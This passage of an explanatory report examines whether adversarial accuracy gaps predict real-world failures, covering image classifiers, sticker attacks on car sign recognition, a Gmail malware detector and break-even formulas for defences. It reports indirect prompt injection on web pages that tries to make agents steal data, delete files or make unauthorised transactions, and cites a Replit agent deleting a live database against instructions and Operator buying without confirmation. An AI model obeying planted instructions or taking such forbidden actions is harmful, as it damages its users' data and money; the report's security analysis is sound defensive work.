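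The researchers then looked for this effect in 20 adversarially trained image classifiers, ten for each type of limit, using two kinds of changed data. Corruptions such as noise and blur affect the object and its background together, so the background remains a useful clue. ObjectNet's photographs, which workers took in their own homes, show objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. The adversarially trained models kept about the same share of their clean accuracy as undefended models on corrupted images, but a smaller share on ObjectNet.

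ObjectNet changes viewpoints as well as backgrounds, so the researchers also ran tests that changed only the background. In one, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same category or a random one. Random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 9.7% for an undefended ResNet-50 and 18.9% for a version trained to withstand large total changes. Nine of the ten models trained with a limit on total change lost more percentage points than the undefended versions, but only five of the ten trained with a limit on the change to each pixel did.

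The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the birds appeared in their usual surroundings. When the surroundings didn't match the bird, all ten models trained with a limit on total change lost more accuracy than their undefended counterparts, as did six of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit. The evidence is therefore strong for limits on total change but weak for per-pixel limits, which are more common in published rankings.

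The gap can also shrink because a model has learned a shortcut that makes it less reliable. Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR-10 images in half of the categories a slight red tint and most images in the other half a slight green one. The more closely the tint matched the category, the more accurate the trained models were on test images with the same tints, both with and without an attack. Accuracy improved up to four times as much under attack, so the gap shrank. But the colour would mislead the models if the tints disappeared or were swapped in use.

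### When the trade-off reverses

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) worked out when defending a model against attacks makes it rely more on misleading cues and when it makes it rely less. To make the mathematics manageable, they replaced adversarial training with two steps. They first trained a simple classifier on clean data and used it to create altered data, then trained a second classifier on the altered data. They compared the two classifiers on test data in which the misleading cue was right only half the time.

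With a limit on each change, the outcome depended on how often the cue matched the right answer in training and how easy the cue was to detect compared with the real feature. To see roughly why, suppose an attack reduces the average signal from every feature by 0.2. The features with the weakest average signal lose the largest share of it, and training then tends to give them less weight.

| Strength of real feature | Strength of cue | Cue matches the answer | Average signal from cue | Share lost by real feature | Share lost by cue |
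|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 60% of the time | 0.4 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% of the time | 1.8 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% of the time | 0.9 | 10% | 22% |

The average signal is the cue's strength multiplied by how much more often it is right than wrong. In the first and third rows, the attack damages the cue more than the real feature, so training on the altered data should reduce reliance on the cue. In the second row, the cue is strong and nearly always right, and the attack makes it more useful relative to the real feature.

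Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their full analysis for limits on each change. Training on perturbed data improved performance when the cue was only moderately reliable, or when it was very reliable but harder to learn than the real feature. When the cue was both very reliable and easier to learn, performance got worse under either type of limit. Standard adversarial training gave matching results.

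This may help explain why Moayeri and colleagues' results were mixed for limits on each pixel. However, Wang and colleagues tested their theory only on artificial data with two features and simple classifiers. In real photographs, it is hard to measure how easily a model learns the bird compared with the sea, so developers can't yet use the theory to predict what a particular defence will do.

### Newer models

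Most of the classifiers in the 2020 study learned from ImageNet alone. Many newer vision models learn from huge collections of images and captions, which could have changed the relationship. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models, including the widely used CLIP and six versions of it trained further to withstand attacks. The defended versions often did worse than standard CLIP on difficult images. They averaged 34.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that people find easy but an older classifier got wrong, although they did about as well as standard CLIP on ordinary ImageNet images.

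This agrees with the 2020 result, but ImageNet-A is an unusual test because it contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that, among models with higher clean accuracy than ResNet-50, each extra point of clean accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A small difference in clean accuracy could therefore produce a large difference on ImageNet-A. The other difficult images used by Jia and colleagues included misleading written labels and scenes optimised to cause errors, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary use.

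Other work suggests that protecting a model against small attacks is often the wrong way to prepare it for everyday changes. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found that, among those with the same architecture, models more resistant to attack tended to be less robust to natural changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a more direct approach, in which a second model learns what natural changes in brightness or contrast look like and the classifier trains on those. On tasks involving such changes, classifiers trained this way were as much as 20 to 30 points more accurate than leading adversarially trained ones.

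*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) found that adversarial training helped bird sound classifiers on data that differed from their training data, and it cites several other studies with similar results. Together with the video and ImageNet-R results, these findings rule out a general claim that defences against attack are useless or harmful in ordinary use. People who want to know whether a defence helps with their own data have to test it on that data.

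Clean accuracy isn't a perfect guide to robustness for newer models either. *CNS-Bench* (2025) compared image classifiers under gradual changes, such as an increasingly cartoon-like style. One recent design was more robust than others with similar clean accuracy, and another was less robust than a competitor it beat on ordinary images. The best model also depended on the type of change. For models that answer questions about images, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 kinds of visual corruption in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

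Synthetic and natural tests can still rank new models differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of how image models learn from one another, found that the ranking of three training methods on natural shifts did not hold on corrupted images. A model trained from scratch scored 72.2% on the corrupted images, while models that had learned from another model scored about 71%. This small difference could be chance, because two of the three methods had only one training run each in that comparison.

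There is less evidence for language models. Taori and colleagues mention an earlier study of word substitutions that also found that robustness to artificial changes carried over only partly to natural ones. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) says that existing evaluations give limited evidence about whether different kinds of text perturbation share effects. Two changes can damage a model's answers equally while disrupting different parts of its computation. When they do, a defence that repairs one kind of damage may not affect the other.

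*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) treats sensitivity to neutral rewording as a problem in its own right. It reports that rewording can shift the outputs of a model's internal components in a consistent direction, and that a short round of extra training to remove this average shift can make the model more stable. An attacker looks for the wording that does the most damage, so correcting the average shift might do little against an attack. For now, there seems to be no good reason to use a language model's accuracy gap to predict how it will handle ordinary users' wording. Testing the model on realistic rewordings measures this directly and takes few resources.

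### What rewording tests miss in agents

Even a test with realistic rewordings measures only part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measure the reliability of AI agents along four dimensions, using twelve metrics. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require skills such as web browsing and reading files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

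None of the tests involved an attack. The agents did each task five times under the same conditions, then again with five rewordings that imitated real users' typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The researchers also made software tools fail at random and changed data formats, for instance by writing "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | What they found |
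|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources | Success often varied between runs; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after rewordings, tool faults and format changes | Close to the maximum for faults and formats; large differences between models for rewordings |
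| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matches its results | Average confidence became more accurate, but on GAIA agents got no better at identifying their own failures |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how much harm this could do | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Rewording had little effect on most of the leading models' accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, which limits the damage from a misunderstanding. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a question slightly may start the wrong web search and make further mistakes at each step. A small drop on a tightly structured task may be a poor guide to how the same model handles open-ended work.

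The scores for tool faults are high partly because the test was easy. The program caused a fault in 20% of calls but retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The agent therefore had to handle a failure in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The researchers say that their faults and format changes cover only some of those that agents meet in practice.

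A test of rewordings can easily miss inconsistency from run to run. Suppose that agent A always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks, while agent B has an 80% chance of completing each task on every attempt. If rewording affects neither agent, both score about 80% before and after it, so both have a gap of about zero. The study's measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. Agent B has only a 33% chance of completing the same task on five consecutive days.

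A model can also be more robust than another but less consistent. In the study, larger models were generally more robust, but smaller ones were often equally or more consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models can find more ways to solve a task, so their behaviour varies more between runs. A buyer who chose a model by its accuracy after rewording might therefore get one whose results are harder to repeat.

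Predictability matters because users who know when an agent is likely to fail can check its work in those cases. If an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and completes 80% of them, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help users tell which tasks will fail. On GAIA, recent models got better at estimating their overall success rate but not at telling their successes from their failures. On τ-bench, they got better at telling the two apart, but for most models, discarding the answers with the lowest confidence still worked no better than discarding answers at random.

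Accuracy after rewording makes up one ninth of the study's overall reliability score. It is one of three parts of robustness, which counts for a third of the score, as do consistency and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues say that other uses may need different weights. They leave safety out of the score and report it separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time could still cause a disaster in the remaining 1%.

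They also matched three well-known failures to metrics that might have revealed the risk. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The researchers list a rewording test only for the Replit case, where it might have shown whether the agent still obeyed the ban on deletion when it was phrased differently. For the other two, they list checks of rule-breaking, consistency and overconfidence. They chose these metrics after the failures and did not test the three systems, so nobody knows whether the metrics would have revealed the problems beforehand.

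## Does the gap predict harm from real attackers?

An accuracy gap measures errors that testers caused on purpose. For such an error to harm anyone, an attacker has to want to cause it and be able to get an altered input to the model. The attack then has to work against the whole product, and the attacker has to gain something from it.

Criminals who alter a fake bank website so that a program for detecting phishing sites classifies it as harmless still have to get people to visit the site and type in their passwords. Apruzzese (2022) points out that people who reach a phishing page are not yet victims, and that most phishing attacks fail. Changes that fool the detector might also make the page look suspicious to visitors. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that researchers should ask whether pages altered to fool models also fool people.

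The detector's accuracy under attack measures only how often the detector fails once an attacker has decided to attack and has reached it.

### Who can reach the model

Many attackers can't reach the model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had enough access for a white-box attack, which requires seeing inside the model, while 34.6% reported enough access for a black-box attack.

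Even black-box attackers may not be able to make enough queries. About 36% of the respondents said outsiders could make no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Most of the published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues reviewed needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only about 5% of respondents had a limit in that range.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small number of exposed systems may partly explain why so few attacks are known. Their respondents could report only the kinds of access they knew about, and many were recruited through personal contacts and online communities, so the percentages are rough. The survey also dates from 2023, before agents that read web pages and e-mail were common.

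### Stickers on road signs

Anyone can alter the input to a car that reads road signs by putting a sticker on a sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks of this kind work on cars that people can buy.

The researchers borrowed or rented four recent cars from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised only STOP signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers recreated three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a car's camera. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed each attack on two publicly available models and hoped it would also fool the cars.

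This gave 30 combinations. For each one, the researchers drove towards the sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the empty roof of a car park. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had also tested the attacks on models they weren't designed on. The two successful attacks targeted the STOP-sign function of the same car, and each worked on all three runs.

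The published success rates did not predict which attack would work on a car. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations. The attack with the lowest rate, 18.9%, hid the STOP sign from the vulnerable car on all three runs when the researchers designed it on one of the two public models, but never when they designed it on the other.

The 6.67% average doesn't describe the risk to any particular driver. None of the attacks worked on three of the cars, but anyone with the right sticker could apparently defeat one function of the fourth whenever they liked. Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers.

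With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail every run about 5% of the time, so some of the 28 failures could come from moderately successful attacks. The tests also took place at low speed on sunny afternoons. Still, 28 failures out of 30 make it unlikely that the published rates apply to these cars.

### Why remembering a sign matters

Wang and colleagues think part of the explanation may be that cars keep signs in memory. They put a sign in each car's view for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

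A car like this stores a sign in memory after detecting it only briefly, so a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work throughout the car's approach. An attacker who wants the car to register a false sign needs to cause only one false detection.

Suppose that the approach consists of *m* stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If an attack works in each stretch with probability *x*, independently of the others, then

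chance of hiding a real sign = *x*ᵐ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ.

The table shows the results for five stretches.

| Chance of success in each stretch | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance of planting a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |

A tester who averaged results over all video frames would report 50% for both attacks in the second row. That figure greatly overstates the danger of a hidden sign and understates the danger of a false one.

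The correction also makes a large difference to real measurements. Wang and colleagues tested the three hiding attacks on research models, with full access to each model. On average, the attacks succeeded on 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% of frames. When the researchers allowed for memory, they estimated that the attacks had a 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2% chance, respectively, of hiding the sign from a car at normal driving speeds.

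The correction can reverse which of two attacks succeeds more often. One earlier paper proposed a hiding attack and a planting attack. With full access to the model, the hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as the planting attack by the usual measure. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, the hiding attack succeeded 45.1% of the time and the planting attack 87.6%.

These are calculations, and the researchers didn't test planted signs on the cars. The formulas also assume that an attack's success in one stretch is independent of its success in the next. If bright sunlight spoils a sticker's pattern during the whole approach, for example, the attack will tend to succeed or fail in all the stretches together, and memory will matter less.

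Memory also can't explain all the results on the cars. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and two attacks defeated another car even though it remembered signs. The researchers couldn't inspect the software, so they don't know why that car was vulnerable.

In experiments with vision systems, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that a physically altered object often fooled the model in some video frames but not in others. They suggest that a system could treat this inconsistency as a sign of an attack. Tests on single photographs can't show whether this would work.

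### A malware detector with several stages

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) studies another product already in use, the system that checks Gmail attachments for malware. A model in this system identifies each file's type so that the system can send the file to a suitable scanner. The model doesn't look for malware itself, but if it gets the type wrong, a malicious file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to recognise it.

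Small changes that kept a file working fooled this model in most cases. Getting a malicious file past the whole system was harder and worked only under certain conditions, because other checks also affect what happens to an attachment. The researchers showed it was possible by sending a file to their own account, with Gmail's permission. Neither that single demonstration nor the high success rate against the model shows how often such an attack would succeed against Gmail.

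They then developed a defence with Google's engineers, and Gmail now uses it. It makes the model considerably harder to fool, though not impossible. They wanted the model to no longer be the easiest part of the system to attack.

Google had adopted the model because it identified many types of ordinary files better than older methods did. Its developers had said they hadn't designed it to withstand attacks. Higher clean accuracy therefore came with a new weakness, which testing only the malware scanners would miss.

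The study also shows why a perturbation budget may not describe a real attacker's limits. A malicious file only has to keep working, so its author can change much of it without anyone noticing, whereas an altered photograph of a cat must still look like a cat. Nasr and colleagues counted the changes mainly to compare how difficult different attacks and defences were.

Evtimov and colleagues also found that weaknesses in deployed systems often came from the way ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate didn't fix them. But a system with several parts gives its owners more chances to stop an attack. Even attackers who knew every component in detail seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so the researchers suggest that systems stop responding after several suspicious inputs.

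### Do most models need protection against attacks?

If so many conditions must hold for an attack to succeed, making the model more resistant may not be the best use of money. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most applications have no immediate need for a model trained or altered to withstand attacks.

Their first reason is that hardening usually lowers clean accuracy. In their example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on clean inputs. Even with these assumptions in its favour, the hardened model has to be more than 94.05% accurate to make fewer mistakes overall. Mądry and colleagues' defence lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, so by the same reasoning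 attacks would have to make up more than 8% of the inputs to justify it.

This result assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%. Under that assumption, it reduces total harm only when attacks make up more than about 5% of the inputs. If falling for an attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, one attack in every 1,800 inputs is enough. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ this much. For example, a bank may recover money that it lent by mistake to an honest customer, but not money that a criminal has moved abroad.

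Their second reason is that attackers usually have easier options. A criminal with enough access to alter a hospital scan unnoticed could change the patient's record instead. A printed pattern on a hat may stop a camera from recognising the wearer, but it also makes them conspicuous to any guard.

In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic fake images or video) to get past a tax office's facial recognition system and obtained $77 million. They did not need to make tiny changes to an image, so the system's accuracy gap under a small perturbation budget would have been little help in predicting this risk.

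Raff and colleagues recommend protecting the rest of the system first. The tax office could have required fingerprints or in-person registration. Other organizations can make users register, have people check a random sample of the model's decisions, or retrain the model regularly so that old attacks are less likely to work.

Raff and colleagues do recommend hardened models for some organisations, including governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. Antivirus software is another case, because attackers can buy a copy and study it indefinitely. When researchers found a way to get malicious files past one such product, Raff and colleagues judged hardening to be one of the few workable remedies.

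The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of how often attacks occur. Raff and colleagues rated the likelihood of each kind of attack largely by their own judgement. They consider white-box attacks impractical against a typical company, but Nasr and colleagues had full access to Gmail's file-type model because Google had published it. A company that publishes its model or uses a published one can't assume attackers lack this access.

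### What attackers have been caught doing

Records of known attacks support the claim that attackers prefer simple methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, concluded that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that contain machine learning. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, they found no case caused by adversarial examples.

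They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. According to Apruzzese's slides on the study, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone, and the company's experts had to check them by hand. The researchers examined phishing pages from this group to see why the detector had trouble classifying them.

This is useful evidence about attacks that left the detector uncertain. But the most successful attack would make it classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence, and such a page wouldn't appear among the uncertain samples. The study therefore can't rule out more sophisticated attacks that nobody noticed.

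Later papers often repeat the conclusion. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, cite it to support their view that gradient-based attacks are impractical against systems that look for intruders on a computer network. They also give a good reason of their own, that outsiders can't normally query such systems. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites the same study, but repeated citations don't mean that anyone has looked for more incidents.

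A lack of recorded attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary mistake. If a spam filter lets through a carefully altered message, its owner may count it as just another missed message. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier work that did find reports of attackers altering inputs to fool models in practice.

Attackers may also have had little reason to use difficult methods while easy ones still worked. Raff and colleagues write that if a company improves its ordinary security but leaves its models unprotected, attacking the models will eventually take the least effort. Nasr and colleagues argue that this was already true in their Gmail case, because fooling the file-type model was easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner.

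### Cheap attacks on agents

Anyone who can publish a web page can attack an AI agent that reads it by hiding an instruction in the page. The attacker doesn't need gradients or a copy of the model, and the same page can reach many different agents. These agents therefore lose much of the protection that other models get from being hard to access.

Such instructions are already on the web. Google searched for them in a collection that gathers 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to daily.dev's summary of Google's findings. Most of what Google found was harmless pranks, basic experiments or attempts to influence search results, but some pages tried to steal data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents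 Browsing the Web* reports that others told the agent to delete all the files on the user's computer, though Google thought the example it published was unlikely to work.

Some attackers have a clearer motive. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* describes a report by the security research group Unit 42, which also found hidden instructions on live websites. The attackers' aims included destroying data and making unauthorised transactions. One attacker tried to get an advert past an AI system that reviews adverts. Unit 42 called this the first such case it had observed.

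These reports count attempts, so they can't show how many agents followed the instructions or how much anyone lost. Google's search also left out social media and, because it covered only public web pages, couldn't find instructions in private e-mails. There could be many more attempts than the reports count, and very few of them could have caused harm.

The most capable attackers may not have turned to these methods yet. In a separate report, Google said it had not seen direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, which are well-resourced hackers who often work for governments. It had seen frequent attempts by private companies to copy its models, but an accuracy gap doesn't measure resistance to copying.

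Tests that plant instructions in web pages or e-mails are closer to real attacks than tests that limit changes to each pixel, because the tester writes in the same places as a real attacker. The attacker's success rate in such a test is therefore more relevant to an agent's owner than an image classifier's accuracy gap is to a car maker. That rate still depends on the quality of the attacks, and Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated as automation makes them cheaper. An owner who tests an agent only against the crude instructions now on the web may get a good result that won't hold against later attacks.

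## How can a gap be turned into an estimate of failures in use?

To turn an accuracy gap into an estimate of failures, we need one more number, the share of inputs that attackers alter. If this share is *q*, and attacks in use work as well as those in the test, then

failure rate = (1 − *q*) × clean error rate + *q* × error rate under attack.

The error rate under attack is the clean error rate plus the accuracy gap, so the formula simplifies to

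failure rate = clean error rate + *q* × accuracy gap.

For the classifier in the opening example, with its 5% clean error rate and 45-point gap, the results are:

| Share of inputs that attackers alter | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5.045% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 50% |

If attackers alter one input in a thousand, the classifier makes 5,045 errors in 100,000 inputs, and attacks account for only 45 of them. Doubling the gap would add another 45. Raising accuracy on unaltered inputs by one percentage point would remove about 1,000.

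Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, use the same formula, written in terms of correct answers. They complain that most papers on attacks and defences consider only the extremes, where attackers alter every input or none.

The formula is simple because it assumes a lot:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs resemble the unaltered test items | The clean error rate in use differs from the one in the test |
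| Attackers start from inputs like the test items and don't choose easy targets | Attacks succeed more often than in the test |
| Attackers have the same budget, knowledge and number of tries as the testers | The gap in use may be larger or smaller |
| Altered test items keep their right answers, and the scoring is correct | The measured gap is wrong to begin with |
| *q* is known and doesn't depend on which model is in use | Comparisons between models can come out the wrong way round |
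| No other part of the product catches errors or adds its own | The model's failure rate isn't the product's |
| All errors do equal harm | A low failure rate can hide most of the damage |

### When is a defended model the better choice?

The formula can show whether a defence is worth the loss in clean accuracy. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports a defended CIFAR-10 model with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack, so its failure rate is 6.4% plus 18.32% of *q*. An undefended model with 99.5% clean accuracy, about the level of the best one in Bunzel's comparison, has a failure rate of 0.5% plus 99.5% of *q* if every attack fools it.

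| Share of inputs that attackers alter | Errors per 10,000 inputs, defended | Errors per 10,000 inputs, undefended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 50 |
| 1% | 658 | 150 |
| 5% | 732 | 548 |
| 10% | 823 | 1,045 |
| 100% | 2,472 | 10,000 |

The defence costs 5.9 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 75.28 points on altered ones. The two models make equally many errors when (1 − *q*) × 5.9 = *q* × 75.28, so

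*q* = 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28) = 7.3%.

The defended model makes fewer errors only if attackers alter more than about 7.3% of inputs. Below that, the other model is the better choice, even though its gap is more than five times as large.

If an error on an altered input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the gain from the defence counts ten times as much, and the threshold falls to 5.9 / (5.9 + 752.8), or about 0.8%.

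Both thresholds depend on the test images resembling those in use. Suppose that on a company's own photographs the undefended model is 90% accurate and the defended one 82%, and that the defended model's accuracy under attack falls by 18%, the average drop that *OODRobustBench* found for similar models on shifted images. The equal-cost threshold rises from 7.3% to 11.5%. It also rises if someone finds a better attack on the defended model.

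Other models give thresholds of a similar size. Mądry and colleagues' defence, if it worked perfectly, would beat an undefended model only when more than 8% of inputs were attacked. Samsinger and colleagues used its measured accuracy under attack instead and got a threshold of about 17%. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared an undefended ImageNet model with two defended ones. The more robust defence beat the undefended model once attackers altered about 7.1% of inputs. The other defence had higher clean accuracy than the more robust one, but it was not the best of the three models at any value of *q*.

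### Weighting each kind of input by how often it occurs

The mixture formula treats all ordinary inputs alike. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide them much more finely, using the operational profile, the probabilities with which different inputs occur in use. They estimate the probability that the model misclassifies the next input, in six steps:

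1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell has the same right answer. The researchers base the size on the smallest distance between two examples with different labels.
2. Find the right answer for each cell. A cell that contains labelled examples takes their label. An empty cell takes the answer that the model gives most often there, which assumes that the model does better than random guessing. A cell with conflicting labels counts as failing every time.
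3. Test the model on random points inside each cell, and use the share it gets wrong as the cell's failure rate.
4. Estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in use. The researchers spread every recorded input into a small hump and add up the humps, so crowded areas get more weight. The records don't need labels.
5. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of use, and add up the results.
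6. Combine the uncertainty in the failure rates and the shares into a standard error. The estimate plus 1.96 standard errors gives an upper limit with 97.5% confidence.

An invented example with three cells shows how different the result can be from accuracy under attack.

| Cell | Share of use | Share of points in the cell that the model gets wrong | Contribution to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
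| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| C | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |

The total is 0.57%. More than half of it comes from cell C, although only one input in a hundred falls there. Every cell contains some errors, so an attacker with a good search could find one in each, and accuracy under attack would be 0%.

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three sets of points in a square and two sets of images. One set of points came from a challenge by the engineering company Siemens Mobility, and the images were MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

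| Data | Error rate on test set | Average failure rate of cells | Failure rate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting raised the Siemens figure because the model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two categories, where inputs were also most common. On MNIST, weighting reduced the figure by about two-thirds because the most common cells were among the safer ones.

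The paper gives an upper limit of 0.4899% for the Siemens data, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That limit seems too tight. It follows from the printed figures only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard errors. If the column does contain variances, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.9%.

The image results need even more caution. The method assumes that all small changes around an image are equally likely in use, but real photographs vary in lighting or angle and rarely through random changes to individual pixels. The 23.4% is therefore a poor forecast for ordinary photographs. Zhao and colleagues accept that the assumption needs checking for each application.

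Images also have far too many cells. Each Siemens input has two numbers, and dividing each number's range into 250 parts produces 62,500 cells. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If each range were divided into just two parts, the number of cells would have 925 digits, and nearly all the cells would be empty.

To get around this, the researchers trained a second network to compress each photograph into 16 numbers, and estimated the operational profile from those numbers. They then tested only the 23,000 most common cells. Each cell takes 6.74 seconds to test, so testing them one after another takes about 43 hours. The researchers reported no confidence limit for either set of images. A cautious tester could count every untested cell as a failure, which would add at most one percentage point to the estimated failure rate if the tested cells covered 99% of use. But that coverage figure would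 depend on how well the 16 numbers describe the photographs.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replaced the most common cells with a random sample of regions around recorded images so that they could calculate confidence limits. They also compared ordinary models with adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the error rate on the test set from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated failure rate. It also lowered the estimate for a simulated underwater vehicle that recognised objects such as pipes and gas tanks. For a real ground robot that read traffic signs, the estimates suggested that adversarial training could do more harm than good. It had lowered the robot's detection score, which is 1 for a perfect detector, from 0.98 to about 0.81.

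None of this covers deliberate attacks. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explicitly covers only changes that arise naturally, because attackers' behaviour is hard to describe with probabilities. The weighting makes sense for natural faults. The paper cites a study of traditional software in which about a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of normal use to appear. A tester who wants fewer failures in use can ignore those bugs, but an attacker who finds one can trigger it immediately.

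### Attackers choose their inputs

In a standard attack test, testers pick the items at random. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the resulting score is an average over typical starting points. Real attackers can choose a convenient starting point or do without one. Spammers, for instance, design images from scratch to get past filters.

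Goodfellow notes that an attacker can also find one input the model gets wrong and send it repeatedly. This could eliminate the defended CIFAR-10 model's advantage. The standard attack fools that model on 24.72% of images, so an attacker who tries ten random images has a 94% chance of finding at least one that works. If the attacker then sends only that image, the model fails on every attack. Its failure rate becomes 6.4% plus 93.6% of *q*, compared with 0.5% plus 99.5% of *q* for the undefended model. The undefended model then makes fewer errors at every value of *q* below 100%, rather than only below the earlier threshold of 7.3%.

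That is the worst case for the defence. It doesn't apply if the system blocks repeated images or the attacker needs a particular item misclassified, such as one specific face. In those cases the defence may still stop most attempts.

Attackers may also target only some kinds of input. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) therefore gives each category its own share of altered inputs. In its spam example, spammers disguise spam and leave legitimate e-mail alone. Suppose a filter classifies 95% of both kinds correctly without an attack, but an adversarial test with equal numbers of each lowers accuracy to 20% on spam and 80% on legitimate messages. The average gap is 45 points, but the gap for spam is 75. If disguised spam makes up 10% of all messages, the filter misclassifies 12.5% of messages, compared with the 9.5% that the average gap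 would suggest.

### Attackers react to the defence

The break-even calculation uses the same *q* for both models, but a defence can change how often people attack. Samsinger and colleagues treat the attacker as a business. If an attempt costs *O*, a success earns *G* and a failure brings an extra penalty *P*, attacking is profitable when the success rate is above

(*O* + *P*) / (*G* + *P*).

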